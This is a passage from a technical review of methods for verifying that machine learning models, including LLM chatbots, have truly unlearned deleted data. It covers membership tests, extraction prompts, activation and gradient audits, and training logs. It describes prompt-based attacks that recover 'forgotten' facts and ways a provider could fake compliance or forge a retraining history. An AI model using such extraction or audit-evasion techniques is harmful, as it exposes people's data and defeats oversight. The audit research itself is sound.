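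The same experiment shows why comparisons before and after deletion need care. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became more probable, by 0.042 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability), because the model had been trained on similar papers. Inserting a particular paper added only another 0.023. Likewise, a provider that removed many similar documents could make one owner's paper less probable without removing the paper itself. *TAPE* (2025), an audit based on the difference between the models before and after unlearning, would have to distinguish this effect from that of removing the paper.

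Other researchers have tried to control the errors statistically. The 70% in the example is a *false discovery rate*, the share of accusations that are wrong. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a procedure that can be added to existing membership tests to keep the expected rate below a chosen level. This would suit an auditor with hundreds of requests to check, but it is less useful to a single owner because the guarantee covers the average over a set of accusations. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) also works with sets of texts, and notes that controlling the error for a single item requires at least one reference model. That requirement brings back the problem that Zhang, Das and colleagues raised.

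Even when a test's false-positive rate is known, a positive result doesn't show which record caused it. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag records that the model never trained on but that closely resemble a training example. They imagine an investigator presenting such a test to a jury, and the accused company discrediting it by showing how often it fails on these near neighbours. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) likewise concludes that a positive score doesn't prove an individual copyright or licensing claim. For example, if two friends upload almost the same group photograph and only one asks for removal, the classifier may remain confident about that person's copy even after it has been genuinely deleted.

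*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes a company's own privacy tests before release from an outsider's claim that the company disputes. A test with an uncertain false-positive rate can still point engineers to likely problems before release, but in a dispute the uncertainty helps the company. Ivan Habernal, a language-technology researcher quoted in RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, takes much the same view as Zhang, Das and colleagues, that membership inference provides evidence but not definitive proof.

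### Asking a language model for the forgotten facts

The owner can ask a chatbot about the deleted material. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested how much such questions recover. Microsoft Research announced it on 30 November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. The study used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter language model, finetuned on TOFU's 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors.

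Gupta and colleagues applied each of six unlearning methods to the same finetuned model. Four change the model's weights. NPO penalises the answers to be forgotten, relative to a reference model, and SimNPO is a simpler version of it. AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers, and RMU redirects the model's internal representations of the forgotten material. The other two leave the weights unchanged. SPUL adds a few trained vectors to the input, and ICUL adds examples that include a wrong answer. The table shows each method's forget quality (the p-value from the comparison with a retrained model) and the share of attempts that recovered information about the two authors in the smallest forget set.

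| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Recovery, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |

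For the recovery test, a second language model wrote prompts in eight general styles, including role play, appeals to authority and unfinished texts to complete. It revised and retried prompts that failed. Testing 40 questions in each style gave 320 results per method. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

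SimNPO had almost perfect forget quality, but the prompts still recovered information in about three-quarters of cases, only 13 percentage points less often than with no unlearning. Elaborate tricks were not essential, since the style closest to a plain question succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Multiple-choice prompts did worst, at 45% to 70%.

These rates probably overstate how much the models retained. A human annotator checked ten answers and disagreed with the automatic decision on three. Two were wrong answers that had counted as recoveries, and one was a correct answer that had just missed the threshold. Ten hand-picked cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

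The more serious gap is that Gupta and colleagues report no recovery rate for a model that never trained on the two authors. Some answers are easy to guess. The study's main example of a successful recovery is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model that had never come across the author might well guess from the name. Other answers are much better evidence. The AltPO model correctly stated that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, and the NPO model reproduced a whole sentence about how another author's parents had influenced their writing. The unlearning clearly left some information in place, but without a retrained model it is impossible to say how much of the 73% to 84% is memory rather than guesswork.

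### Why success and failure are not equally informative

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without any special prompting. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks. An auditor who ran only this test would have reported that all four methods worked. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which here relied on word overlap, a poor measure when answers may be in another script. But the same models still produced at least some of the information when prompted in English.

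A failed attempt to extract content may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) trained models to release a secret in response to one prompt, then ran the unlearning methods GradDiff or NPO until a standard check indicated that the content was forgotten. The prompt still produced the secret every time. None of the audits the paper compared caught every kind of leak. An owner who sees only a model's chosen answers may also miss knowledge that the answer probabilities would reveal. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic research, 14 of 23 unlearned models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

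A successful attempt shows that the model can reveal the information. If the owner only wanted to stop the chatbot from revealing a home address, this shows that the unlearning failed. It doesn't show that the company skipped the deletion, because the address may also appear in documents that nobody asked to remove. The model may also produce the address without having been trained on a remaining copy, since *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that models can infer a seemingly forgotten fact from related facts that remain. Zhang, Das and colleagues note that writers who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books, which a model could have learned from encyclopedia pages about the books.

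How much a query result proves depends on how likely it is if the company kept the data, compared with how likely it is if the company deleted it. Suppose a fact appears on several other websites, and a model outputs it 80% of the time if the company kept the owner's page and 75% of the time if the company deleted it. Recovering the fact multiplies the odds that the company kept the page by 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07, so it is almost no evidence. Now suppose the owner tries to extract an unusual 50-token passage that appears nowhere else. The chance of success is perhaps 20% if the company kept the page and one in a million if it didn't. Success multiplies the odds by 200,000, while failure multiplies them by only 0.8. The best queries therefore test for exact wording, or for arbitrary details that exist only in the deleted text, but failing to recover these is only weak evidence of deletion.

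The test must also not supply the answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that many recovery tests put new information into the model, so the tester can't tell what was there before. This is clearest when the tester trains the model further, but a detailed question can also give away much of the answer. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects tests in which the tester optimises numerical inputs instead of writing words. An owner with ordinary query access couldn't run those tests anyway. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppressed behaviour from real forgetting.

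### The privacy cost of a sensitive test

An auditor could reduce these uncertainties with more queries, exact probabilities and good comparison models. But Tang and colleagues show that this creates a privacy risk for people who never asked for deletion, because queries that can detect a skipped deletion can also reveal whether their records are in the training data.

In this setup, a dishonest provider calculates the correct unlearning update but applies only a fraction η (eta) of it, from 0 (no update) to 1 (full compliance). The auditor follows the agreed procedure but is curious about the retained data. It knows the forget set, can train comparison models on similar data, and sees the model's probabilities with random noise added, but not its weights or gradients. The proof also requires a convex loss and assumes that the auditor chooses queries without reference to z, the retained record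 whose membership is in question.

For a query x, two differences matter. C(x) is the difference in the model's answer between full and partial unlearning, which the auditor needs to see in order to catch the provider. M(x) is the difference between a model trained with z and one trained without it. For n training records, they are approximately

C(x) ≈ −((1 − η)/n) · ⟨h, G⟩

M(x) ≈ −(1/n) · ⟨h, g⟩

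Here h describes how the answer to x changes with the model's weights, G is the sum of the forget set's gradients, and g is the gradient of z, all rescaled by the curvature of the loss. The auditor's choice of query affects only h. If g and G point in similar directions, any query that makes C(x) large also makes M(x) large. This would happen if z were a portrait very similar to the ones due for deletion.

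The strength of the link is

κ = (|ρ| / (1 − η)) · (‖g‖ / ‖G‖)

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between g and G. Let α and β be the audit's rates of false accusations and missed failures, as before, and let A be the auditor's advantage in guessing whether z was in the training data, with 0 for random guessing and 1 for certainty. Then

A ≥ min(κ, 1) · (1 − α − β) − error terms

If κ is 0.2 and the audit's two error rates add up to 0.1, A is at least 0.18 before subtracting the error terms. At A = 0.18, an auditor choosing between two equally likely possibilities would be right 59% of the time instead of 50%. Because of the factor 1/(1 − η), catching a provider that applied 90% of the update takes more sensitive queries than catching one that applied none of it.

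The theorem is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In the case Tang and colleagues emphasise, the training set grows while the number of queries and the noise stay fixed. The effect of a fixed number of deleted records on the model's answers then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the audit also loses its ability to detect cheating. The main term in the bound shrinks about as fast as one of the error terms subtracted from it, so the guarantee may be empty. The problem is easier to understand from the formulas for C(x) and M(x) than from the final bound.

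The experiments are more persuasive. On a small artificial dataset with a convex loss, the measured leakage was consistently above the theoretical minimum calculated without the error terms. Most retained records shared almost nothing with the forget set and were hardly exposed, but a few were at considerable risk. When the forget set was at most a tenth of the data, κ was about 0.2 or more for the record at greatest risk. Larger forget sets exposed individual records less.

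No one has proved this for neural networks, but Tang and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested classifiers on shopping records and CIFAR-10. As the number of queries rose from one to 30, the audit made fewer errors and the guesses about retained records became more accurate. Retained pictures were more exposed when the whole forget set came from their category. Adding noise to the answers doesn't remove the trade-off, because it weakens both signals equally and the auditor can compensate with more queries.

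The extra harm depends on what the public can already see. If anyone can query the photograph classifier and read its probabilities, a stranger with the same resources could learn as much as the auditor. The audit adds risk when the company gives the auditor more queries or more detailed answers than ordinary users get. Giving an auditor both the original and the unlearned model is riskier still, because *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) uses the two together to work out which records were in the training data.

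*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* proposes separating internal audit access from query access. As in Tiwary and colleagues' method, the provider strengthens the signal and filters the answers, but only an auditor with internal access sees the unfiltered signal. This limits what strangers can infer, but it also hides the signal from a data owner who can only query the model.

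## Inspecting the inside of both models

An auditor who can only query a model sees only its outputs. An image classifier turns a picture's pixels into several layers of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, before it assigns a probability to each category. Two models can produce the same probabilities from quite different activations. Zhou, Zhu and Liu showed that a provider can satisfy checks based on outputs alone without changing how the model represents the deleted data internally.

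With internal access, an auditor can look for that change directly by comparing the two models' activations for the deleted pictures, or by using gradients to measure how much the model would still learn from them. An auditor with the full weights can even try to reconstruct the pictures.

### Gradients: how much the model has left to learn

Zhou, Fu and Dai (2024), in *TruVRF*, describe a data broker who collects data from many people, sells it to model providers, and has a contractual right to copies of the original and unlearned models. To test a model, the broker trains a copy of it briefly on some chosen pictures and calculates its *sensitivity*,

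MS = Σ |θᵢ − θ′ᵢ| / r

where θᵢ and θ′ᵢ are the values of a weight before and after this training and r is the learning rate. For a single step of ordinary gradient descent, this is the sum of the absolute gradients. If three weights change by 0.0004, 0.0001 and 0.0005 at a learning rate of 0.01, the sensitivity is 0.1. A model that already knows the pictures has little to learn from them, so its sensitivity should be low.

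The broker uses sensitivity to look for three kinds of cheating. The simplest is ignoring the request. Removing the data should raise the model's sensitivity to the category concerned, because fewer examples of it remain in the training data. The broker therefore suspects a provider whose two models differ in sensitivity by less than about 1%. This check was right 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 89% on a set of facial expressions. However, a broker with both models could detect an ignored request more directly by comparing their weights, and a provider that did some unrelated further training might pass the sensitivity check.

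A provider may instead delete only part of the data. To estimate how much it removed, the broker trains shadow models on different amounts of data from the category and measures how sensitivity changes with each extra batch. If every 100 pictures change sensitivity by 0.5, and sensitivity rose by 4.5 after unlearning, the provider removed about 900 pictures. In tests with 500 to 2,500 deleted pictures, the average error was between 4.8% and 8.2%, depending on the dataset. All twelve published estimates were too low, so an honest provider would regularly seem to have removed slightly less than it did. A provider that failed to delete 5% of the requested pictures would be hard to distinguish from an honest one.

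The third kind of cheating is to delete other pictures from the same category instead of the requested ones. To detect this, the broker compares the unlearned model's sensitivity to the requested pictures with its sensitivity to pictures it never trained on. If the model is much less sensitive to the requested pictures, they are probably still in it. The check was right about 90% of the time after retraining, and 84% to 86% of the time after SISA, which retrains only the affected shards.

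This last check is a form of membership inference that uses gradients. Zhou, Fu and Dai compared it with an ordinary membership attack, which was right 88% of the time on an overfitted model but only 52% on a model that did almost as well on new pictures as on its training data. They report 92% for their own check, but don't say for which of the two models. The check's accuracy probably depends partly on overfitting too, because, as Zhou, Zhu and Liu point out, the gradient of the usual training loss contains the difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. If the model gives the correct category a probability of 0.99, the gradient will usually be small whether or not the model trained on the picture. The broker is therefore partly measuring the model's confidence, which anyone who sees the output probabilities could also measure.

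### Recovering deleted pictures from the weights

Reconstructing a deleted picture from the unlearned model would be much more direct evidence. Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, propose that a trusted third party obtain the weights before and after unlearning and try to recover training pictures from each. The third party then compares the results with the picture that was supposed to be deleted, using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. It concludes that the provider carried out the request if it finds a close match before unlearning and none afterwards, and that the provider didn't if it finds a match both times.

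The recovery relies on a mathematical result about how some networks learn. Take a classifier with two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and let M(θ; x) be its output for picture x. With long enough training, and apart from their overall scale, the weights approach a solution of the form

θ = Σ λᵢ · yᵢ · ∇M(θ; xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

where ∇M is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The finished weights are thus a weighted sum of contributions from individual training pictures. The third party knows θ but not the pictures, so it starts with random candidates and adjusts them, together with the λᵢ, to minimise

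‖θ − Σ λᵢ · yᵢ · ∇M(θ; xᵢ)‖²

plus a penalty for negative values of λᵢ.

However, λᵢ is zero for every picture except those closest to the boundary between categories. A clear photograph of a dog may therefore contribute nothing to the sum, in which case the third party can't recover it this way. Xu, Zhu and Zhou add a second stage that changes each recovered picture slightly to strengthen the model's output for it. This is meant to bring more of them close enough to a real training picture to count as a match.

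When they deleted individual pictures, the similarity scores changed clearly for those pictures but not for the retained ones. Accuracy and membership inference showed no clear change for either group. They also found that some unlearning methods based on fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the deleted pictures' influence. Sarmasarkar and colleagues and Ye and colleagues disagree about whether fine-tuning unlearns, and this finding adds a third view.

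If the third party couldn't recover the picture from the original model either, the comparison is inconclusive. The theory also assumes that the unlearned model has converged to a solution of the same form, with the deleted pictures missing from the sum. This assumption is reasonable after full retraining, but an approximate method may move the weights away from any such solution. Recovery could then fail even though the pictures still influence the model.

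The theory covers only *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Many modern networks don't have this property. The search is also large. Earlier work on this kind of recovery typically used at least twice as many candidate pictures as training pictures, which for the classifier in the photograph example would mean optimising 100,000 pictures at once. If the recovery worked, the third party would see other people's photographs along with the 200 due for deletion.

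### How Representation Unlearning Verification works

The method that Zhou, Zhu and Liu propose, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), needs only activations. The auditor runs the same picture through the original and unlearned models and calculates four measures of how the activations differ:

- *Activation route shift* looks at which units respond. It compares the units with positive values in each model, and separately the 10% with the largest values, and averages the two results. If 40 units are positive in the original model, 35 in the unlearned one and 25 in both, the two sets overlap by 25 out of 50, which gives a shift of 0.5 for that half of the measure.
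- *Representation shift* is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations.
- *Neighborhood persistence gap* looks at the ten reference pictures whose activations are most similar to the picture's. If six of the ten are the same in both models, the overlap is 6 out of 14 and the gap is 0.57.
- *Manifold rank drop* looks at how well the picture fits in with others of its category. The auditor measures its similarity to the nearest reference picture with the same label and ranks this against the same figure for the reference pictures. If the photograph ranks above 80% of them in the original model and 35% in the unlearned one, the drop is 0.45.

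The best layers to examine depend on what the provider removes. The auditor uses the last layer before the final classification for a whole category, and averages over the earlier layers for individual pictures from several categories. Using the last layer for individual pictures reduced accuracy from 95.7% to 74.2%.

Large values don't show that the provider unlearned the right pictures, because any update can change a model's activations for everything. The auditor therefore draws an equal number of retained pictures as controls, matched by category when the request covers individual pictures. The test then has five steps:

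1. The auditor puts the values from different layers on a common scale and averages them.
2. For each measure, the auditor subtracts the controls' average from the forget set's average.
3. The auditor shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "control" 1,000 times and recalculates the four differences each time. Each picture's four values stay together, so the shuffling preserves any correlation between the measures.
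4. The auditor expresses each real difference as a number of standard deviations above the average of the shuffled ones.
5. The auditor takes the second-largest of the four results. The provider passes if this is higher than the second-largest result in about 95% of the shuffles.

The last step requires at least two measures to agree. Suppose the four results are 2.4, 1.8, 0.6 and 0.3. If the measures were independent and normally distributed, the threshold for the second-largest result would be about 1.3, because each measure would exceed that value about 10% of the time by chance, and two or more would do so about 5% of the time. The second-largest result here is 1.8, so the provider would pass. It would fail with results of 5.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because only one measure shows a clear change.

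The rule suits a test that must work with many unlearning methods, because they affect activations in different ways. Amnesiac, which trains on wrong labels for the deleted data, mainly changed which units responded and the overall direction of the activations. SSD, which weakens the weights most important to the deleted data, had more effect on the last two measures. Requiring all four measures to agree reduced accuracy on individual pictures from 95.7% to 86.4%, while accepting any one of them reduced it to 90.1%.

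As in EVE, the null hypothesis is that the provider didn't unlearn the data. The 5% is therefore the intended rate of missing a provider's failure to unlearn, and the test sets no fixed limit on the rate of false accusations against honest providers.

### What the accuracy figures cover

Zhou, Zhu and Liu report a mean accuracy of 98.9% for requests to remove a whole category, or one person's identity from a face-recognition model. The mean is 94.9% for requests to remove a random 10% of the training pictures, drawn evenly across categories. Both are averages over three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the face dataset FaceScrub) and six unlearning methods.

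For each dataset and type of request, they trained ten original models and made ten requests to each. They applied every method to every request and audited each result ten times with different controls and shuffles. Each combination of dataset, method and request type therefore had 1,000 audits, though these came from only ten independently trained original models. Averaged over the three datasets, the results were:

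| Method | Whole category | 10% of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| SISA | 99.3% | 95.6% |
| SCRUB | 99.1% | 95.2% |
| SalUn | 98.8% | 94.8% |
| Amnesiac | 98.4% | 94.1% |
| SSD | 98.2% | 93.7% |

These are all rates at which RUV accepted a model after the provider had run the method. It therefore wrongly rejected an honest provider's model about 1% of the time for whole categories and 5% for individual pictures. The two headline averages exclude trials in which a provider cheated.

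They also don't show how much influence each method removed. If SSD had left clear traces of the deleted pictures, accepting its model would still have counted as correct, because the provider had run SSD. RUV tests whether the model changed and whether the change was concentrated on the requested data, so a data owner still needs separate evaluations of the unlearning method.

Other experiments tested whether RUV would accept models that had changed in the wrong way. For requests covering individual pictures in CIFAR-10, it rejected 94.7% of models trained further on all the data, 93.7% of models that had unlearned an equally large set of other pictures, and 92.9% of models trained further on the pictures due for deletion. The rates were higher for requests covering whole categories. The last result is somewhat surprising, because three of the four measures record how much the activations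 changed but not whether the model forgot anything. Possibly the original model already labelled almost all of these pictures correctly, so the extra training changed little.

RUV is less good at catching a provider that removes most of the pictures it was asked to delete. When the provider left only a quarter of those pictures out of retraining, RUV accepted 6.8% of the models for whole categories and 3.7% for individual pictures. When it left out three-quarters, RUV accepted 84.2% and 64.7%.

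Small requests are a more serious problem for the owner of the 200 photographs. When Zhou, Zhu and Liu reduced the request from a tenth of CIFAR-10 (5,000 pictures) to 1% (500 pictures), RUV's accuracy fell to 80.6%. The 200 photographs are 0.4% of the company's data, so accuracy would probably be lower still. At 1%, RUV still did better than TruVRF, which reached 71.3%, and TAPE, which compares the two models' outputs and reached 66.9%.

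The shuffling is valid only if an update without unlearning would have affected the forgotten and control pictures alike. This is plausible in the experiments, which select pictures at random within each category, but one person's photographs may share a camera, a house and the same few faces. An unrelated update might affect them more than the controls, and the auditor could mistake this for unlearning. The problem is greater when a whole category is to be forgotten, because the controls must then come from other categories. Zhou, Zhu and Liu acknowledge that equal group sizes don't guarantee a fair comparison.

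### What RUV needs from the provider

The auditor needs both models, the forget set, retained pictures as controls, and a fairly large reference set. Accuracy on individual pictures was 95.7% with 10,000 reference pictures and 87.5% with 1,000. The auditor must also trust the software that reports the activations.

In return, the audit itself is quick. It took 4.4 seconds for a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 91 seconds for TruVRF. A standard membership test took under two seconds, but it first needed almost six hours to train shadow models. RUV also worked on seven network designs, with accuracy between 91.1% and 96.0% on individual pictures.

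RUV doesn't verify that the model submitted to the auditor is the one customers use. The company could unlearn the photographs in one copy, submit that copy and keep the original in service. Zhou, Zhu and Liu explicitly leave this problem outside their method. The auditor could send the same pictures to the public service and the submitted model and compare the answers, but this would again rely on outputs the company controls. A cryptographic proof that a given model produced a given answer would be stronger evidence.

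The auditor also needs to check the original model, because the comparison depends on it. An owner who saved the classifier's answers before making the request could help the auditor confirm that the company handed over the right original model.

### An audit score for language models

The audit score of Tiwary and colleagues rests on the average gap in log-probability between the original and unlearned models. For a question x with a known answer y of T tokens, the gap is

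G(x, y) = (1/T) · Σ [log P₀(yₜ) − log P_u(yₜ)]

where P₀ and P_u are the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to each token, given the question and the earlier tokens. If the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, and the unlearned model gives each a tenth of that, the gap is ln 10, or about 2.3. The audit score is the AUC for telling the forget set from the retain set by this gap, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

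Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods and generally treated a score of 0.95 as sufficient. The table gives the scores for forgetting 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors in language models with three and eight billion parameters, and for the two parts of MUSE.

| Method | TOFU, 3B | TOFU, 8B | MUSE news | MUSE books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEU | 0.695 | 0.797 | 0.597 | 0.646 |
| DPO | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.820 | 0.658 |
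| GradAscent | 0.543 | 0.623 | 0.681 | 0.574 |
| GradDiff | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.869 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| PDU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.837 | 0.958 |
| RMU | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.529 |
| SatImp | 0.755 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| SimNPO | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.839 |
| UNDIAL | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.837 | 0.918 |
| WGA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Eight methods reached 0.95 on TOFU with the smaller model and nine with the larger one, but only four did so on each part of MUSE. These scores are somewhat flattering because Tiwary and colleagues used four measures of the difference between the models, including the gap in log-probability, and reported each method's highest score. The choice of measure can matter a great deal. In one comparison, GradDiff scored 1.0 on three measures and 0 on the fourth. To convince anyone else, a provider would have to choose the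 measure before seeing the results.

The score also doesn't measure forgetting. GradAscent scored 0.983 when it was used to remove two TOFU authors from the larger model, although the model's answers about those authors still contained about 72% of the informative words that were in the correct answers but not in the questions. On the MUSE books, RMU scored only 0.529, although the model's answers contained almost none of the forgotten information. The model could no longer answer questions about the retained material either, so there may have been little difference left to measure between the forgotten and retained material.

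Tiwary and colleagues give models with low scores extra training, which aims for an average gap of about 6 on the forget set and close to zero on the retain set. A gap of 6 means that a typical token is about 400 times less likely than before. The extra training raised the scores of CEU, GradAscent and SatImp to 1.000 on TOFU with the smaller model. But once a provider trains directly for a high score, the score is mostly evidence that this training worked. It is calculated from the known answers, and as Cho and colleagues found with the truth ratio, a model can become less likely to produce one wording but still be likely to produce another.

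### What the score can prove to a user

Suppose a novelist asks a company to remove her stories from a chatbot, and the company replies that it has, citing an audit score of 0.99. She can't recalculate the score because she doesn't have either model or the retained texts. If she doesn't trust the company's statement that it removed her stories, she has no better reason to trust its score. The score is evidence only when someone independent can check it, although Tiwary and colleagues describe it as evidence a provider can offer a user.

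An auditor with both models and the relevant texts could do so. A high score would show that the second model assigns the novelist's text a lower probability than the first did, and that the drop is larger than for the retained texts. The score doesn't come with an error rate, but the auditor could add one by shuffling the labels, as in RUV. A high score would be useful evidence that the company had made a change aimed at her stories, though not that the change was the right size.

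The company can't make the check public by releasing the models. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone with access to the weights might use the deliberately enlarged gap to extract the text the user wanted removed. They therefore consider the method unsuitable for models with open weights.

Even a confirmed score would provide little evidence about the chatbot that the public uses, because in the proposed deployment the original model still drafts every answer. When a draft's gap is too large, the original model generates another, up to three more times, without the main words of the rejected drafts. If the gap is too large in every draft, the system sends the one with the smallest gap.

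In one example, the original model correctly answered that a fictitious author had won the Tolstoy Literary Award. A model unlearned with DPO replied that it wasn't sure it could answer, while the full system named a different prize. The user no longer sees the deleted fact, which may be enough if the aim is to stop the chatbot from repeating it. But comparing activations before and after the request would show no change in the model that writes the answers.

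## Proving that the deletion procedure was run

The checks of a single deletion described so far all look for its effects in a finished model. A company could instead prove that it ran an agreed deletion procedure. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) makes the main argument for this approach, which is that a model's weights can't prove that a record was absent from the training data, because different datasets can produce the same model.

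### Different data, same model

For example, {1, 3} and {2, 2} both have an average of 2, so someone who sees only the average can't tell whether the data included a 3.

Two different datasets can produce the same training steps as well as the same final model. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the average of the data. The datasets {1, 3} and {2, 2} both average 2, so with either one the weight goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. If a company trained on {1, 3} and the owner of the 3 asked for its removal, a company that also held two 2s could keep its model and claim to have trained it on {2, 2}, and every step it reported would be arithmetically correct.

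Neural networks have the same weakness because each update uses the average gradient of a small batch, and different batches can have very similar averages. Thudi and colleagues call two datasets *forgeable* if data from one can replace data from the other with almost no change to any update. In experiments, they found such replacements for standard models and datasets, with a small error at each step.

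If unlearning only means having weights that training on the retained data could have produced, a company may be able to meet the definition without changing its model. Thudi and colleagues therefore conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of an algorithm. An auditor can check only whether the company used a particular algorithm that was designed to be audited. The audit requires an algorithm that removes a record's effect and evidence that the company ran it correctly.

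The argument is strongest against definitions that compare one unlearned model with one retrained model. It is weaker against certified unlearning, whose guarantee already applies to an algorithm.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions based on a retrained model are generally not auditable. It proposes replacing the retrained model with a statistical test of independence that an auditor can apply to a model's outputs. The test still wouldn't show which procedure the company had run.

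### How hard the coincidences are to produce

The photograph classifier has far more weights than the one-number model, so a matching batch is much harder to find. If the company trains on 50,000 pictures in batches of 100, thirty passes take 15,000 steps. About a third of the batches would contain at least one of the 200 photographs, so the company would need about 5,000 substitute batches, each producing nearly the same change in every weight as the batch it replaced.

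Zhang and colleagues also consider the scenario unrealistic because the company would present the same weights after every deletion request, and a verifier who had seen several supposed retrainings would notice. They add that the coincidences depend on small batches. When every step uses the whole dataset, removing a record changes the average by a fixed amount. For example, the average of {1, 2, 2, 3} is 2, but it falls to about 1.67 without the 3. Few companies could train this way as a safeguard, however, because it is slow and, as Sarmasarkar and colleagues found, can work badly.

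Exact duplicates are an easier case. If another user has uploaded an identical copy of a photograph and the company hasn't yet trained on it, the company could substitute that copy for the original without changing any update. Thudi and colleagues ask whether the company could then justifiably leave the model alone. An owner who only wants the picture's influence gone would have to say no, because the influence is unchanged. The argument for leaving the model alone is that the other user has agreed to the use of an identical picture.

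These replies make a forged history less likely in practice, but a verifier still can't establish from the weights alone which data the company trained on. The verifier also needs evidence of how the company produced the weights.

### A log of the retraining

A *proof of retraining* is a log of the retraining run. It grew out of *proof of learning*, an earlier method for showing that someone had done the work of training a model. For each step t, the log contains the weights after the step, w_t, the batch of data, d_t, and the update rule, g_t, with settings such as the learning rate. In the definition that Zhang and colleagues use, the log is valid if two conditions hold at every step:

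‖w_t − g_t(w_{t−1}, d_t)‖ ≤ τ

d_t ∩ F = ∅

The inequality means the step is reproducible. An auditor who applies the update rule to the previous weights and the recorded batch must get the recorded new weights, within a tolerance τ. The other condition means the batch contains nothing from the forget set F.

The tolerance is necessary because computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can affect the answer. In single-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different graphics cards may add up the same gradients in different orders. With τ set to zero, an auditor using different hardware from the company's would probably reject a genuine log.

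A generous tolerance, on the other hand, can let large errors through. As Thudi and colleagues explain, a log of this kind shows only that each step is plausible. The auditor starts every step from the recorded weights, so the check misses small errors that can build up in the model over many steps. If each of 15,000 steps may be off by 0.001, the permitted errors can add up to 15, even before later steps amplify them.

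The log would also be large. If the classifier has ten million four-byte weights, one copy of them takes 40 megabytes, and a copy for every step takes about 600 gigabytes. Checking every step takes as much computation as retraining. An auditor could check a random sample, but might miss a few false steps among thousands of genuine ones.

The photographs' owner couldn't run this check, because the log contains other people's pictures and the company's weights. An auditor with procedure access could run it, but would also have to confirm that the last model in the log is the one customers use. Zhang and colleagues assume that a verifier can confirm this, and say that the check would otherwise be impossible.

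### Retraining on protected hardware

An auditor wouldn't need to repeat the calculation if the company had run it on a machine that its staff couldn't interfere with. Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022) built such a system in *Proof of Unlearning*, using SGX, a feature of some Intel processors. SGX sets aside a protected area of memory, called an *enclave*, and isolates the program and data inside it from the rest of the machine. It can also issue an *attestation*, a signed statement that identifies the program in the enclave. The data owner checks the signature through Intel's attestation service and confirms that the program is the one agreed on.

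Before the deletion, the company must prove that its current model was trained on the owner's data. Afterwards, it must prove that it produced the new model by correctly running the unlearning procedure on the current one. Without the first proof, the company could correctly run the procedure on a model unrelated to its service.

Weng and colleagues use SISA, which trains separate models on separate shards of the data. The company adds each shard's data in slices and saves a submodel after each slice. If one of the photographs is in the second-to-last slice, the enclave goes back to the submodel saved before that slice and retrains it on only the last two slices. In earlier measurements, SISA was 2.45 to 4.63 times as fast as full retraining.

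A widely used version of SGX left only about 94 megabytes of memory for applications, and a newer one left 188. The system therefore keeps most data and submodels in ordinary memory outside the enclave, where the company could tamper with them. The enclave keeps a secret random number for each submodel, which it uses to detect changes when it reads the submodel back. It also verifies the chain of retrained submodels, so the owner only has to check the final one.

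To stop the company from answering customers with a different model, Weng and colleagues add another protected program that monitors later predictions.

The data owner no longer has to trust the company's staff, but does have to trust Intel and whoever reviewed the program. The system guards against several kinds of tampering, including restoring an old saved state. It doesn't protect against attacks that extract the processor's secret keys by observing side effects of its work, or attacks that divert a running program from its intended steps. Someone who stole the signing key could produce convincing attestations for work that was never done.

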